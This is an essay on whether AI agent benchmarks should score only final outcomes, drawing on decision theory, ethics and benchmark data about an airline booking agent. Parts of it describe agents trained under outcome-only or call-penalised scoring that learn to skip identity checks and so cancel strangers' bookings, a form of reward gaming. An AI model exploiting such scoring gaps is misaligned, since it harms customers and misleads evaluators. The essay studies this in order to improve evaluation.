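The airline then puts the agent to work on 100,000 cancellation requests, 200 of which come from strangers who have obtained a booking number. Assume that the check always exposes them. An agent trained on equal scores will cancel about 100 bookings for strangers, while one trained on unequal scores will cancel almost none but make about 50,000 more lookups. (With a small penalty for each tool call, training would favour skipping the check, and all 200 strangers might succeed.) A consequentialist would surely accept the extra lookups to save 100 travellers from losing their flights.

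The first three premises imply that the equal scores were accurate. The check changed nothing in any of the training runs, so it added no value there. Training on these accurate scores still produced the worse agent. The airline can also end up with the worse agent without any training, if it tests two finished agents, finds that both pass every task, and buys the one that makes fewer calls.

One solution is to put some strangers into the training set. The agent would then sometimes cancel a booking for the wrong person, which would change the final state, so a score based on that state could penalise the mistake. This is probably the best solution where designers can do it, but they have to think of the danger first. If they copied 1,000 real conversations, they could expect about two strangers among them, and other dangers may be rarer or harder to simulate.

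Henry Sidgwick made the same point about praise and blame in *The Methods of Ethics*. He argued that utilitarians deciding which qualities to praise should mainly consider how useful the praise would be, rather than how useful the quality is. Self-love may be necessary to society, but people already have plenty of it, so utilitarians don't need to praise it as a virtue. Similarly, an agent that is already polite in every conversation learns nothing from training scores that reward politeness, however much customers value it.

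Sidgwick's reasoning can justify more than a tie-breaker. An evaluator might score an agent that refused an unverified customer above one that gave her the refund she was owed, if scoring this way led to better results over the next 100,000 requests. The run with the worse outcome would then get the higher score. The evaluator would still be following Foot's simple thought, but applying it to the choice between scoring rules, where the better state is the one with fewer stolen bookings.

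A defender of the fourth premise could suggest keeping two numbers, one to record what each run achieved and another to train the agent. That would work if nobody acted on the record. But people mostly run benchmarks to act on the results, and the number they need depends on what they plan to do. Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* describes a benchmark of 507 business tasks, which the company ran 20 times on each of 12 models. Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi-K2.6 passed almost the same share of their runs, 37.91% and 37.66%. Kimi passed at least once on 84.22% of the tasks and Opus on 70.02%, but Opus passed all 20 times on 13.81% of the tasks and Kimi on only 3.16%. Someone who can discard failed attempts and try again has reason to prefer Kimi. An airline whose agent gets one chance with each customer would care more about consistency.

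### The practical case for scoring the ending

If effects can justify a score, then the good effects of scoring only the ending count in favour of the axiom, and they don't depend on any theory of final value. For example, in one task on ThinkingBox, the system on which Microsoft ran these tests, a traveller asks a support agent for a quiet room, away from elevators and ice machines. At the start, the booking lists no special requests and a support ticket is open. At the end, the booking must include the request and the ticket must show that the agent solved the problem.

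Microsoft contrasts this with a test that requires four tool calls in a fixed order: get the booking, get the customer's profile, modify the booking and update the ticket. An agent would fail that test if it looked at the ticket first, left out the profile because it didn't need it, or repeated a lookup after a temporary error, even though it could still have got the traveller her quiet room. The test is brittle in the way Anthropic's engineers warned about, because it measures how closely an agent follows one reference path.

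The reference path also tends to reflect the designer's own habits. Suppose one designer always opens the customer's profile before changing a booking, and another never does. If each writes a test based on her own routine, the same agent will pass one and fail the other. The designers would agree much more easily on what the final booking should look like. Their habits can still affect which end state they choose, such as whether the agent has to close the ticket itself. But a designer who includes that requirement in the expected state has to present it as a result that somebody wants, and others can then dispute it.

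Checking the ending also takes little time. The scoring program turns the final database into a hash, a short string calculated from all the data, and compares it with the hash of the expected database. Running twelve models 20 times on each of 507 tasks produces 121,680 transcripts, and a person who spent two minutes on each would need more than 4,000 hours to read them. Most of the work is in building the tasks. The designers have to write starting records and an expected ending for each task, and make sure that the agent itself caused the ending. In ThinkingBox, the agent can change records only through the tools it has for the task, and every attempt starts from a fresh copy of the data.

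Evaluators who score only outcomes can still keep the transcripts and learn from them. Microsoft used them to find out why runs failed. On average, 77.5% of a model's failed runs involved a tool error or an unsuccessful lookup from which the agent didn't recover. In another 12.1%, the agent made the wrong change, and in 2.5% it never tried to make the change. This breakdown covers only failed runs, so it would not include a run that skipped a required step and still passed.

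Microsoft does not always score by the database alone. The agent should tell the traveller that the hotel can't guarantee a quiet room, but the database doesn't record whether it did, so a second language model reads the reply and answers one yes-or-no question about it. Task writers can also test the tool calls when a task requires or forbids a particular action. The profile lookup and the identity check both leave the database unchanged, so comparing final databases would not distinguish an agent that skipped a needless lookup from one that skipped the identity check and would have given a stranger the refund.

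## What counts as the same world state

The two airline databases match because their designers chose to record bookings and refunds but not lookups. Many companies also keep an access log, a file that gains a line whenever someone opens a customer's record. If the world state includes that file, the checking agent's run ends with one more line than the skipping agent's. The axiom then no longer requires equal scores, even though the agents behave as before.

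The axiom lets the evaluator choose how to describe the state, which creates a dilemma. Under a coarse description, plainly different procedures can reach the same state and must then get the same score. If the description includes the full sequence of states and actions, no two different procedures reach the same state, so the axiom never requires them to get the same score.

### Too coarse or too fine

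Suppose the state records only whether the booking is cancelled. An agent that refunds the customer and an agent that sends her money to a stranger then reach the same state, so they must get the same score. That is clearly wrong, and the obvious fix is to record where the money went as well. Even then, the agent that checks and the agent that skips the check reach the same state. Someone who objects to that can ask to add the access log to the state, and someone else can ask to add the wording of each message.

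With enough of these additions, the world state includes the full history. Looking up the email address twice then leads to a different state from looking it up once, and writing "Good morning" leads to a different state from writing "Hello". An evaluator could give each distinct history a random score and still satisfy the axiom.

Describing the world state in more detail can weaken the axiom but never strengthen it. Let o₁ be a coarse description and o₂ a finer one, so that any two procedures that match under o₂ also match under o₁. Every score that satisfies the axiom under o₁ then also satisfies it under o₂, and usually some other scores do too. In the earlier table, the database gave three states for the four procedures, so two of them had to score alike. A log of tool calls gives each procedure its own state, so the axiom no longer requires any of them to score alike. A defender of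 the axiom can therefore answer any objection by adding detail, but the axiom then rules out fewer scores.

A snapshot state records how things are at the end, but not how they came to be so. Even so, the way things are at the end includes traces of what happened earlier. For example, the customer remembers whether anyone asked for her email address, and the airline will get a bill for every call to the language model. An evaluator must either record all such traces, which is nearly the same as recording the history, or have a reason for thinking that the omitted ones don't count.

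### Outcomes that include the choosing

The economist Amartya Sen calls the final result without the process that led to it a culmination outcome, and the result together with the process a comprehensive outcome. Sen (1997), in *Maximization and the Act of Choice*, argues that preferences may be sensitive to how a choice is made and who makes it. One of his examples is a guest at a garden party who would be delighted if the host led her to the most comfortable chair, but who won't take it herself while others are looking for seats. She consistently prefers being given the best chair to taking a worse one, and taking a worse one to grabbing the best one. An observer who sees only where she sits will think that she can't make up her mind about the chair.

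Sen's later article, *Consequential Evaluation and Practical Reason* (2000), applies the distinction to ethics. It discusses Arjuna, a warrior in the Indian epic *Mahabharata*, who hesitates before a battle because he would have to kill people himself, including some he loves. Krishna tells him to do his duty whatever the consequences. Sen sides with Arjuna's concern for consequences, and counts as one of them the fact that Arjuna himself would do the killing.

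In the airline case, the culmination outcome is a cancelled booking and a refund. The comprehensive outcome also includes whether the agent confirmed who was writing. Sen's terms make it easier to say what two evaluators disagree about, but they don't determine how much of the process, which also includes details like the greeting, belongs in the outcome.

### Rewriting a rule as a ranking

In philosophy, consequentialising is a general method for including the morally relevant facts about an act in its outcome. James Dreier's method in "Structures of Normative Theories" (1993) is to take the features of an act that a moral theory treats as relevant and "build them into the consequences". If the theory forbids breaking promises, the new version counts a broken promise as a bad consequence. An act is then right if no available alternative has better consequences, and the theory's verdicts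 stay the same. Portmore's *Consequentializing* (2009) describes an increasingly common view that this works for any plausible theory.

The method depends on a broad idea of an outcome. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing*, philosophers now standardly take an act's outcome to include everything that would be the case if someone performed it, including the act itself. The airline's rule about identity becomes a ranking in which a world where a booking is cancelled without confirming identity is worse than an otherwise similar world where that doesn't happen. If the rule is absolute, the ranking has to make the violation outweigh everything else. *Consequentializing and Its Consequences* (Schroeder 2017) considers a ranking of this kind for a ban on lying, which gives lies infinite disvalue.

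Some rules require a different ranking of outcomes for each person. Suppose Abe can stop Bert and Carl from breaking their promises only by breaking his own. Two broken promises are worse than one, so under a ranking that everyone shares, Abe should break his promise, but common-sense morality requires him to keep it. Consequentialisers therefore often let Abe rank outcomes from his own position, where he has a special responsibility for his own actions.

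Does every theory fit? Brown (2011), in *Consequentialize This*, argues that some don't. He defines the outcome of an act as the entire possible world that would result, and a theory as consequentialist if its right acts are always the best ones in exactly one complete ranking of worlds. He proves that a theory meets this definition exactly when it satisfies three conditions:

- Agent neutrality: if two people face the same set of worlds, the same choices are right for both.
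- No moral dilemmas: at least one available choice is always right.
- Dominance: if x is right and y is wrong in one choice, y is never right in a choice that includes x.

The rule for Abe fails agent neutrality. Brown illustrates a failure of dominance with a theory that counts an act as right if it produces at least 80% as much well-being as every alternative. When the available worlds have well-being of 120, 100 and 80, the threshold is 96, so choosing the world with 80 is wrong. If a world with 60 replaces the one with 120, the threshold falls to 80 and choosing the world with 80 becomes right. The world with 100 was available and right to choose both times, so no fixed ranking of worlds can give these verdicts.

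All of these theories still satisfy instrumental invariance. Brown's model assigns rightness to worlds within each choice, so if right options score 1 and wrong ones 0, two ways of bringing about the same world in that choice get the same score. Even a theory on which every option is wrong satisfies the axiom, since it gives everything 0. With outcomes this rich, the axiom is weaker than consequentialism, because a theory can satisfy it even if it can't be consequentialised.

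In Brown's model, consequentialism still has some content because a world must keep its rank when the chooser or the other options change. This requirement matters only if the same world can be an option in more than one choice. Brown assumes that it can, but concedes that the assumption is unrealistic. If no world that one person could choose is open to another, agent neutrality "would have no bite". The problem with fine descriptions therefore returns when we compare choices instead of procedures.

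Consequentialising also threatens the argument from the value of outcomes, on which procedures get their value from the states they bring about. W. D. Ross and E. F. Carritt objected that if broken promises are bad, they are bad because it is wrong to break a promise. Similarly, someone may rank the skipping agent's world lower only because the agent broke a rule in it, in which case the state gets its value from the procedure. Portmore and others reply that reasons to act come from reasons to prefer outcomes, since people act to make the world go one way rather than another. If they are right, acts still get their value from states, but one of those states is "the agent cancelled without checking", which is no longer a snapshot.

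### Hammond's decision trees

The economist Peter Hammond used a related condition in 1988 to argue that a rational person must maximise expected utility, the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. A decision tree shows a problem as a series of choices and chance events, with a consequence at the end of each branch. Hammond's consequentialism requires that if two trees offer the same consequences, a person should choose the same ones from each, even if the trees have different shapes.

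Thoma (2018), in *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability*, explains the argument through a puzzle that Maurice Allais published in 1953. Someone draws one of 100 numbered tickets, and each lottery pays as follows:

| Lottery | Tickets 1–89 | Tickets 90–99 | Ticket 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | $5 million | $0 |
| B | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| C | $0 | $5 million | $0 |
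| D | $0 | $1 million | $1 million |

Many people prefer B to A, because B is safe, and C to D, because C offers a much bigger prize for a slightly lower chance of winning. Suppose Frieda has these preferences but chooses only after learning whether the ticket is one of the last eleven. If it is, both problems offer her the same choice between a certain million and ten chances in eleven of five million. If she takes the certain million in both, she has followed B in the first problem and D in the second. She would have picked C over D if she had chosen at the start, so the timing of her choice changed what she got in the second problem.

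Hammond proved, under some technical assumptions, that only a person who maximises expected utility can avoid such reversals while choosing what she prefers at each point, taking her later choices into account. Frieda does not maximise expected utility, at least if the consequences are amounts of money.

But she could describe the consequences differently. Winning nothing after turning down a certain million might feel much worse than winning nothing in a gamble she would probably have lost anyway. If these count as different consequences, preferring B to A and C to D is no longer inconsistent. Hammond was willing to include in a consequence anything that should affect the decision. Critics objected that this makes his condition empty, because a detailed enough description can make any pattern of choices look consistent. For example, if each consequence includes the tree it came from, two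 different trees never have the same consequences.

The charge doesn't apply to a person who cares only about money. Thoma points out that such a person could still have the Allais preferences, and regret would not explain them. Hammond's condition constrains her, because what she cares about determines how outcomes are described.

Thoma also considers letting people value gambles themselves, not only what they might win. Someone who wants certainty badly enough could then reasonably choose a safe option that is worse than the alternative whatever happens. Even the principle against choosing such an option, which most critics of expected utility accept, would lose its support. If there is no limit on what a person may care about, hardly any general principle of choice can hold.

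### Broome's limit on detail

John Broome proposed in *Weighing Goods* (1991) that two outcomes count as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. His example is Maurice, who prefers visiting Rome to mountaineering because mountains frighten him, and prefers staying at home to visiting Rome because sightseeing bores him. Yet he prefers mountaineering to staying at home, so his preferences seem circular.

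Maurice explains that staying at home is cowardly if the alternative is a mountain, but not if it is Rome. He therefore counts staying at home as two different outcomes, depending on the alternative. Under Broome's rule, this defence works only if it is rational to care about that difference. If it isn't, staying at home is the same outcome in both cases and Maurice is inconsistent. Without the rule, people could escape any charge of inconsistency by inventing a new outcome.

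In the airline example, Broome's rule rejects both extremes. Runs that differ only in the greeting, "Good morning" or "Hello", belong to the same state because the greeting gives no reason to prefer one run to the other. A refund to the customer and a refund to a stranger belong to different states. Two evaluators can follow the rule and satisfy the axiom but still disagree about the identity check. One who thinks there is good reason to prefer the checked run will put the runs in different states and may score them differently. One who thinks only the refund matters will put them in the same state and score them equally.

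The rule does avoid the dilemma, because the axiom now forbids an evaluator from scoring two runs differently without a difference that justifies it. This is a useful ban on arbitrary scoring, such as penalising an agent for using an unusual tool when the designer can't say why that matters. But a deontologist can accept this version as readily as a consequentialist, so it can't support the view that only results matter. Anyone who uses it to show that the identity check is irrelevant must already assume that the check is irrelevant.

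Small differences are also a problem for the rule. Nobody could justify a preference between a refund that takes 40 seconds and one that takes 41. If those count as the same state, so do refunds that take 41 and 42 seconds, and after enough steps a 40-second refund counts as the same state as a three-hour one. To avoid this, the evaluator has to treat every second as a reason, however slight, to prefer one refund over another, or choose an arbitrary cutoff.

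### Adding one bit to the state

In reinforcement learning, a designer can put a small part of the history into the state. Let b be a bit that starts at 0 and changes permanently to 1 when the agent breaks the rule. The checking agent ends in (cancelled and refunded, b = 0) and the skipping agent in (cancelled and refunded, b = 1). A value function can give these states 1 and 0, which makes it a gated score that counts a success only if the agent broke no listed rule. The identity-check rule from the earlier table violated the axiom when the state was just the database, but satisfies it when the state also includes b.

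The scoring program needs a second bit, c, to set b, which becomes 1 if the agent calls the cancellation tool while c is 0. The program sets c to 1 when the agent confirms the customer's identity. A later identity check doesn't change b back to 0.

Adding one bit per rule to the state records far less detail than keeping the whole history. Ten such bits multiply the number of states by 1,024, whereas an agent with ten tools can make 10²⁰ different sequences of twenty calls. The axiom still requires the same score for an agent that confirms identity by email address and one that uses a name and zip code, if they do the rest alike, because they reach the same state. But a designer adds a bit because she already thinks the rule matters, just as an evaluator using Broome's test has to decide which differences give a reason.

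In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021), Abel, Dabney and colleagues studied what a designer can achieve without such additions. A Markov reward may depend only on the current state, the action and the next state. They considered three ways to specify a task: a set of acceptable policies, an ordering of policies, or an ordering of runs. For each, they proved that there are tasks that no Markov reward can express. One example is "always move in the same direction" on a grid where the state is the agent's position. Four policies are acceptable, one for each direction. The reward for stepping left from one square can't depend on which way the agent moves from the others, so no reward makes these four policies better than all the rest.

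The airline's rule gives another example. Consider three runs of four steps, with the database as the state:

1. Check identity, wait, cancel, refund.
2. Check identity, check again, cancel, refund.
3. Wait, wait, cancel, refund.

The airline wants runs 1 and 2 to score equally and both to beat run 3, since one check is enough. Checking and waiting leave the database unchanged. Let x be the reward for a check while the booking stands, y the reward for waiting, and γ the discount per step, as before. The last two steps earn the same total, R, in every run. The scores are

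run 1: x + γy + R

run 2: x + γx + R

run 3: y + γy + R.

If runs 1 and 2 get equal scores, then x = y, and run 3 gets the same score too. So no Markov reward on the database gives the airline what it wants, because such a reward can't make the value of one step depend on an earlier one. It can still score every lookup, which outcome-only scoring can't do. Adding c to the state solves the problem, because the designer can then give 1 for a cancellation when c = 1 and 0 when c = 0.

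Abel and colleagues also gave an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward or reports that there is none. They ran it on randomly chosen sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions, testing 200 sets for each setting. In nearly every setting, some sets had no suitable reward, and the share that had one fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. A later paper, *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024), gives exact conditions for when a suitable reward exists for three classes of task: those with several objectives, those that involve attitudes to risk, and "modal" tasks, which concern what could happen as well as what does.

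### What would have happened otherwise

Some evaluations depend on what would have happened otherwise, which even a complete history leaves out. Suppose two patients take an experimental drug and die. The first would have survived on the standard treatment, and the second would have died on either. The doctor did the same thing both times and got the same result, but many people would say that the choice of drug harmed only the first patient.

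*An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (Koch, Imai and Strzalecki, 2026) gives a theory of such judgments. Let d be the treatment, with 1 for the new drug and 0 for the standard one, and let y₁ and y₀ indicate whether the patient would survive on each. An ordinary utility function depends on the treatment and its result. A counterfactual utility function, ũ(d; y₀, y₁), depends on the treatment and both possible results. It can express "do no harm" by treating a death the new drug causes as worse than a death it would have prevented.

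Suppose that out of 1,000 patients, 640 would survive on either treatment, 200 on neither, 100 only on the new drug, and 60 only on the standard treatment. Then 740 would survive on the drug and 700 on the standard treatment, so a doctor who counts survivors will choose the drug. Another doctor assigns a penalty of 2 to each death that the drug causes and 1 to each death that it would have prevented. The total penalty is 60 × 2 = 120 for using the drug and 100 for withholding it, so this doctor will choose the standard treatment, although 40 more people die.

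Critics think such results discredit the approach. Gelman and Mikhaeil (2025) illustrate the problem with Russian roulette. The player survives the first gun with probability 5/6 and the second with probability 6/7. They set the utility at 1 if the player survives the first gun but would have died with the second, and at 0.5 for the reverse. If the two results are independent, the first gun has an expected utility of 5/42 and the second 3/42, so under this approach the player should choose the more dangerous gun.

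Koch and colleagues respond by applying the same numbers to a judge who can release an arrested person or require cash bail. Bail would prevent a new arrest in 1/7 of cases and cause a new arrest in 5/42 of cases. A judge who thinks that causing harm through state coercion is worse than failing to prevent it could reasonably choose release. They argue that the utility function is foolish in the gun example but not in every decision.

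They also answer the charge of incoherence. The usual axioms for expected utility can fail if a person's preferences range only over what happened, but they hold if the preferences range over full descriptions, including what would have happened under the other choices. An extra axiom turns a counterfactual utility back into an ordinary one. Adding detail to the description again restores consistency, as it did for Maurice and Frieda. This time the result has content, because the expected-utility axioms also restrict how preferences combine with probabilities, which instrumental invariance alone does not.

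Nobody can see both y₀ and y₁ for the same patient, which is the harder problem. A trial would show survival rates of 74% and 70%. Those rates also fit a population of 1,000 in which 700 people survive on either treatment, 40 survive only on the new drug and nobody survives only on the standard one. In that population the drug causes no deaths, so the same cautious doctor would prescribe it, but she can't tell from the trial data which population she has. Koch and colleagues give axioms for the utilities that avoid this problem, which are sums of separate terms for each possible result, but her rule isn't such a sum. The designers of a scoring program for an AI agent can often see both outcomes by restoring the starting data and trying a different action.

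### Costs, delays and side effects

Many supposed counterexamples to the axiom are ordinary differences in outcome that the evaluator forgot to record. If one agent issues a refund in two minutes and another takes three hours, the databases match, but the second customer has waited much longer. Koch and colleagues mention a standard utility of the form y − c·d, where c is the cost of choosing option 1, which needs no facts about what would have happened otherwise. Evaluators can handle time limits like the earlier penalty for tool calls, by including the number of steps in the state.

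Side effects are harder to list in advance. Abel and colleagues repeat a remark by Michael Littman and others that it is difficult to put a dollar figure on scuffing a wall. Two household robots might both deliver a cup of coffee, but one scrapes the wall on the way. If the state records only the coffee, both robots get the same score. The scrape remains after the robot stops, so even a snapshot of the final state could include it.

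One can test whether a case is a real counterexample by removing these differences and checking whether the judgment stays the same. Suppose one agent finds a booking by its number, while another opens the records of 500 other customers before finding the right one. The second agent would normally be slower and cost more to run, and its transcript would contain 500 people's addresses, which somebody could steal. To remove these differences, suppose both agents take the same time and cost the same, and the airline deletes both transcripts immediately, before anyone reads them. If the second agent still deserves a lower score, the reason must be something it did, because no difference between the end states could explain it. The case would then be a real counterexample to the axiom for snapshot states. A defender of the axiom could include the 500 lookups in the state, but would then be scoring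 part of the history.

The same test works for the identity check. If the lookup is free and instant, and the customer never notices it, the only remaining difference is that the airline has a careful agent in one case and a careless one in the other. Neither run caused that difference, but it could easily influence someone's score. Using a single model for both runs removes it. This is possible because language models choose partly at random, so the same model may check identity in one conversation and skip the check in the next. Anyone who then no longer wants to score the runs differently had been judging the agent, while anyone who still does must think that cancelling a booking without knowing who is asking is a fault in itself, even when the right person gets her money.

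## Lucky results and what a result shows about ability

The skipping agent cancelled a booking without knowing who was asking, and the person turned out to be the customer. Even someone who sees nothing wrong with that in itself can object that the agent took a risk and got lucky. The final state doesn't show the risk because it records only what happened.

In a simpler example, two doctors each treat a patient with the same infection. One prescribes a treatment that cures 90% of such patients, and the other prescribes one that cures 50%. The treatments cost the same and have no side effects, and both patients recover. The realised outcome, the state that actually came about, is the same for both doctors, but the outcome distribution, which gives the probability of each state that a procedure might lead to, is different.

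The axiom therefore has two versions:

- Realised version: procedures that reach the same state must receive the same score.
- Distribution version: procedures that give the same probability to every state must receive the same score.

The realised version requires equal scores for the two doctors, but an evaluator who follows the distribution version could give them 0.9 and 0.5.

### Why an evaluator has to choose

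The two versions also disagree when the odds are the same but the results differ. Suppose the doctor with the 50% treatment prescribes it to another patient, who stays ill. The distribution version requires the same score for both of her prescriptions, while the realised version allows different scores.

Hardly any useful score can satisfy both versions. In the realised version, a run's score is V(s), where s is the state reached. In the distribution version, it is U(P), where P is the procedure's outcome distribution. The 50% treatment has the same P whether or not it works this time, so a score that satisfies both versions must have V(cured) = U(P) = V(ill). This score would be no use to patients, because it rates illness as highly as a cure. By the same argument, it must give equal marks to any two states that a single procedure might reach.

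Averaging over many cases reduces the conflict. If each doctor treats 1,000 patients, about 900 recover with one treatment and 500 with the other, so the average realised score is close to the expected score. But the average reflects only the situations the test includes. If every customer in a test is genuine, the skipping agent gets a perfect average however many conversations it has.

### Jackson's three drugs

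Probabilities depend on what one takes as known. If the customer is known to be genuine, both airline agents were certain to refund the right person, so their distributions match. But the skipping agent did not know this, and on the information it had, there was a small chance that it was cancelling someone else's flight (0.2% in the earlier example, with 200 strangers among 100,000 requests). The distribution version permits a lower score for the skipping agent only if the probabilities are based on what the agent knew rather than on all the facts.

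A case published by the philosopher Frank Jackson in 1991 gives a reason to use the agent's information. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* quotes it in full. Jill, a physician, has to treat John for a minor but not trivial skin complaint. Drug A will very probably relieve the complaint without completely curing it. One of drugs B and C will cure John completely and the other will kill him, but Jill can't tell which is which.

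Suppose a complete cure has a utility of 100, partial relief 90 and death −100. If B and C are equally likely to be the cure, each has an expected utility of 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × (−100) = 0. Drug A has an expected utility of 90, so Jill should prescribe it, even though it has no chance of being the best drug for John and B and C each have a 50% chance. The case therefore also refutes the rule that people should do whatever is most likely to turn out best.

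Philosophers describe this using several senses of "ought". In the fact-relative sense, Jill ought to prescribe whichever drug is the cure. In the evidence-relative sense, she ought to prescribe A. In the belief-relative sense, what she ought to prescribe depends on what she believes, which may differ from what the evidence supports if she has misread the medical literature.

If Jill gambles on B and John recovers completely, a score based on these utilities and the realised outcome gives her 100, ten more than a careful doctor who prescribed A. That ranking depends on V, which the axiom doesn't specify, but the realised version creates a problem whatever V is. If a colleague runs a free, instant laboratory test, learns that B is the cure and prescribes it, her patient ends up in the same state as John. She and Jill must therefore get the same score, although Jill had a 50% chance of killing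 John.

An axiom of expected utility theory, which the encyclopedia calls stochasticism, closely resembles the distribution version. Under this axiom, which options are permissible depends only on their possible outcomes and the probabilities of those outcomes. Someone can accept this without maximising expected utility, for instance by giving extra weight to the worst case. Describing the outcomes in more detail weakens the distribution version, just as it weakens the realised one.

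Some philosophers still give priority to the fact-relative sense, including Carlson, Graham and Driver, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*. A defender of this view could say that Jill was right to prescribe B and still blame her for doing it. The usual objection is that Jill can't follow advice that depends on facts she doesn't have. Jackson wrote that people must act on "what is available to us at the time" (quoted in Heydari Fard 2018, *Decision-Theoretic Consequentialism and the Desire-Luck Problem*).

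This objection is weaker against a score, because an evaluator gives the score after the choice, when the facts are known. The score will affect later choices if the agent learns from it, but an agent can learn to choose well from actual outcomes. Over 1,000 patients, guessing between B and C would average about 0 and prescribing A would average about 90, so the agent would learn to prefer A. Learning from outcomes works badly when the danger never appears in training, as with the airline that trained its agent only on genuine customers.

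### Moral luck

People often praise and blame each other based on how things turn out. Suppose two drivers neglect to have their brakes checked, and a child runs into the road in front of one of them. Most people will blame the driver who kills the child much more than the one who gets home safely, though both took the same risk.

Bernard Williams and Thomas Nagel made such cases famous in the 1970s. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* (2004), moral luck occurs when we can correctly judge a person morally even though much of what we judge her for depends on things she can't control. Williams expected the phrase to sound like an oxymoron, because many people think morality is the one area where luck doesn't count. One of his examples is a painter, loosely based on Gauguin, who leaves his family to paint in Tahiti. Williams thought only success could justify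 his choice, and the painter can't know when he leaves whether he will succeed.

Nagel contrasted cases like the drivers' with the control principle, which holds that people can be morally judged only for what they control. Like the distribution version, the principle supports giving the drivers equal scores. Anyone who accepts moral luck can give them different scores.

Nagel distinguished several kinds of luck, and the distribution version removes only some of it. Resultant luck is luck in how an action turns out, which the agent that skipped the check had when the customer proved to be genuine. Circumstantial luck is luck in the situations someone faces. An agent has this kind if it would also skip the check but happens to receive only questions about baggage. Its answers put nobody's booking at risk, so they lose no points even when the score is based on probabilities.

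Heydari Fard argues that luck also returns in Jackson's own theory, which evaluates decisions partly by the desires behind them. Those desires depend on influences outside a person's control, so someone may have the right ones only by luck. This is a serious problem for a theory of blame. An airline choosing a booking agent can ignore it, because the airline wants to know how the agent will behave, not whether it deserves credit.

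### Outcome bias

In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) ran five experiments to test whether people who blame the unlucky driver more really believe that results matter or are making a mistake by their own standards. They told participants everything relevant that the decision-maker had known, including the probabilities, and then how things had turned out.

In one case, a man of 55 has had to give up work because of chest pain. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. His physician decides to go ahead. Twenty students rated this decision on a scale from −3, incorrect and inexcusable, to 3, clearly correct. The average was 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died. Each student rated both versions, placed far apart in a list of 15 cases. Many said they had repeated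 their earlier answer, which probably made the difference smaller.

The first four experiments all found an advantage for decisions that turned out well:

| Experiment | People | What they rated | Scale | Average advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | Medical decisions | −3 to 3 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 41 | Medical decisions | −30 to 30 | 3.5 to 5.0, by type of case |
| 3 | 40 | Choices between gambles | −30 to 30 | 9.9 |
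| 4 | 29 | Medical decisions | −30 to 30 | 2.9 |
| 4 | 25 | The physician's future competence | 0 to 100 | 3.4 |

A fair roulette wheel settled the gambles, so the results could not reflect hidden knowledge or skill. In one, a man could choose between $200 for certain and an 80% chance of $300. People rated his decision to gamble 7.5 on average if he won and −6.5 if he lost. If he took the $200, they rated that choice 15.1 on average when the gamble would have lost and 9.3 when it would have won. So the gamble's result affected their ratings even when he had turned it down.

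In the fifth experiment, no one saw two versions of the same case. Each of 111 students imagined that a classmate was choosing a deck of cards for both of them, and that a red card would win them $20 each. One deck had equal numbers of red and black cards, and the other had an unknown mix. In two of the four conditions, the classmate drew from the unknown deck first and the evenly split one next. When both draws won, 13 students became more willing to let the classmate choose again and one became less willing. When both lost, three became more willing and 12 became less willing. Yet the classmate who lost had chosen better, because a black card from the unknown deck is a reason to switch decks and a red card is a reason to stay.

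After their first experiment, Baron and Hershey asked eight students whether outcomes should count in judging a decision. Seven said no and one was unsure. Four of the eight believed they had ignored the outcomes, but all four had rated the successes higher. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023) repeated the experiment online with 692 people and had different people judge the good and bad outcomes. Decisions with good outcomes were rated 0.77 to 1.1 standard deviations higher, and the effect appeared even among people who said that outcomes shouldn't count.

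These findings weaken one kind of support for the realised version, the feeling that the skipping agent did nothing wrong because the customer got her money. That feeling may come from the same bias. But Baron and Hershey asked people to judge the thinking behind a decision, and it isn't a mistake to look at the result when judging what the decision achieved.

Results can also be fair evidence about a decision. Judges often don't know what risks a decision-maker accepted, and a bad outcome then makes it more likely that the risks were high. Baron and Hershey note that it is reasonable to suspect somebody decided badly after a space-shuttle accident. Judges make a mistake when they already know everything the decision-maker knew and still let the outcome change their verdict.

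People who test AI agents usually don't know how often an agent's method would fail, so each result is some evidence of the failure rate. But once a tester sees in the transcript that the agent never asked who was writing, and knows how many strangers write in, a good outcome is no further evidence about the risk.

Luck can even affect which answers a test counts as correct. *Evaluating AI Decisions Under Uncertainty* (Helzner, 2026) discusses systems that decide whether an insurance claim needs a specialist. If the insurer labels past decisions "correct" whenever the claim later settled without trouble, careless decisions that did no harm count as correct, and sensible decisions about claims that deteriorated unexpectedly count as incorrect. A new system could then score well by matching careless decisions that happened to turn out well. Helzner would keep such tests but add one that checks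 whether the system's choices respond to probabilities and stakes as a stated standard, such as expected utility, requires.

### The espresso machine

The idea that a means is worth only what it brings about also appears in epistemology, the study of knowledge. In Plato's *Meno*, Socrates points out that a true belief about the road to Larissa will get a traveller there just as well as knowledge, which makes it hard to explain why knowledge is better. Reliabilists hold that knowledge is, roughly, true belief from a reliable process, one that usually produces true beliefs.

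Zagzebski, in *The Search for the Source of Epistemic Good* (2003), argues that reliability can't explain why knowledge is more valuable than mere true belief. A reliable espresso machine is good because espresso is good, but a good cup tastes the same if it comes from a machine that usually fails. In the same way, a reliable source doesn't make a true belief any better.

Goldman and Olsson (2009), in *Reliabilism and the Value of Knowledge*, set the argument out in steps:

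1. Knowledge is reliably produced true belief.
2. If a belief is true, the fact that a reliable process produced it doesn't make it more valuable.
3. So knowledge is no more valuable than true belief from an unreliable source.

They point out that Zagzebski's case for the second step assumes that only true belief matters in inquiry. The airline version needs a similar assumption, that only the refund matters. On that assumption, a refund is worth no more when it comes from the checking agent.

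Zagzebski still thinks knowledge is better than true belief. She thinks the mistake is to treat a belief as the product of a machine. In her view, believing is more like acting, and an act can be better because of its motive, such as a love of truth. Her solution needs a believer whose motives belong to the belief, so it doesn't apply to the espresso machine, where giving the machine credit for the cup wouldn't make the coffee taste any better.

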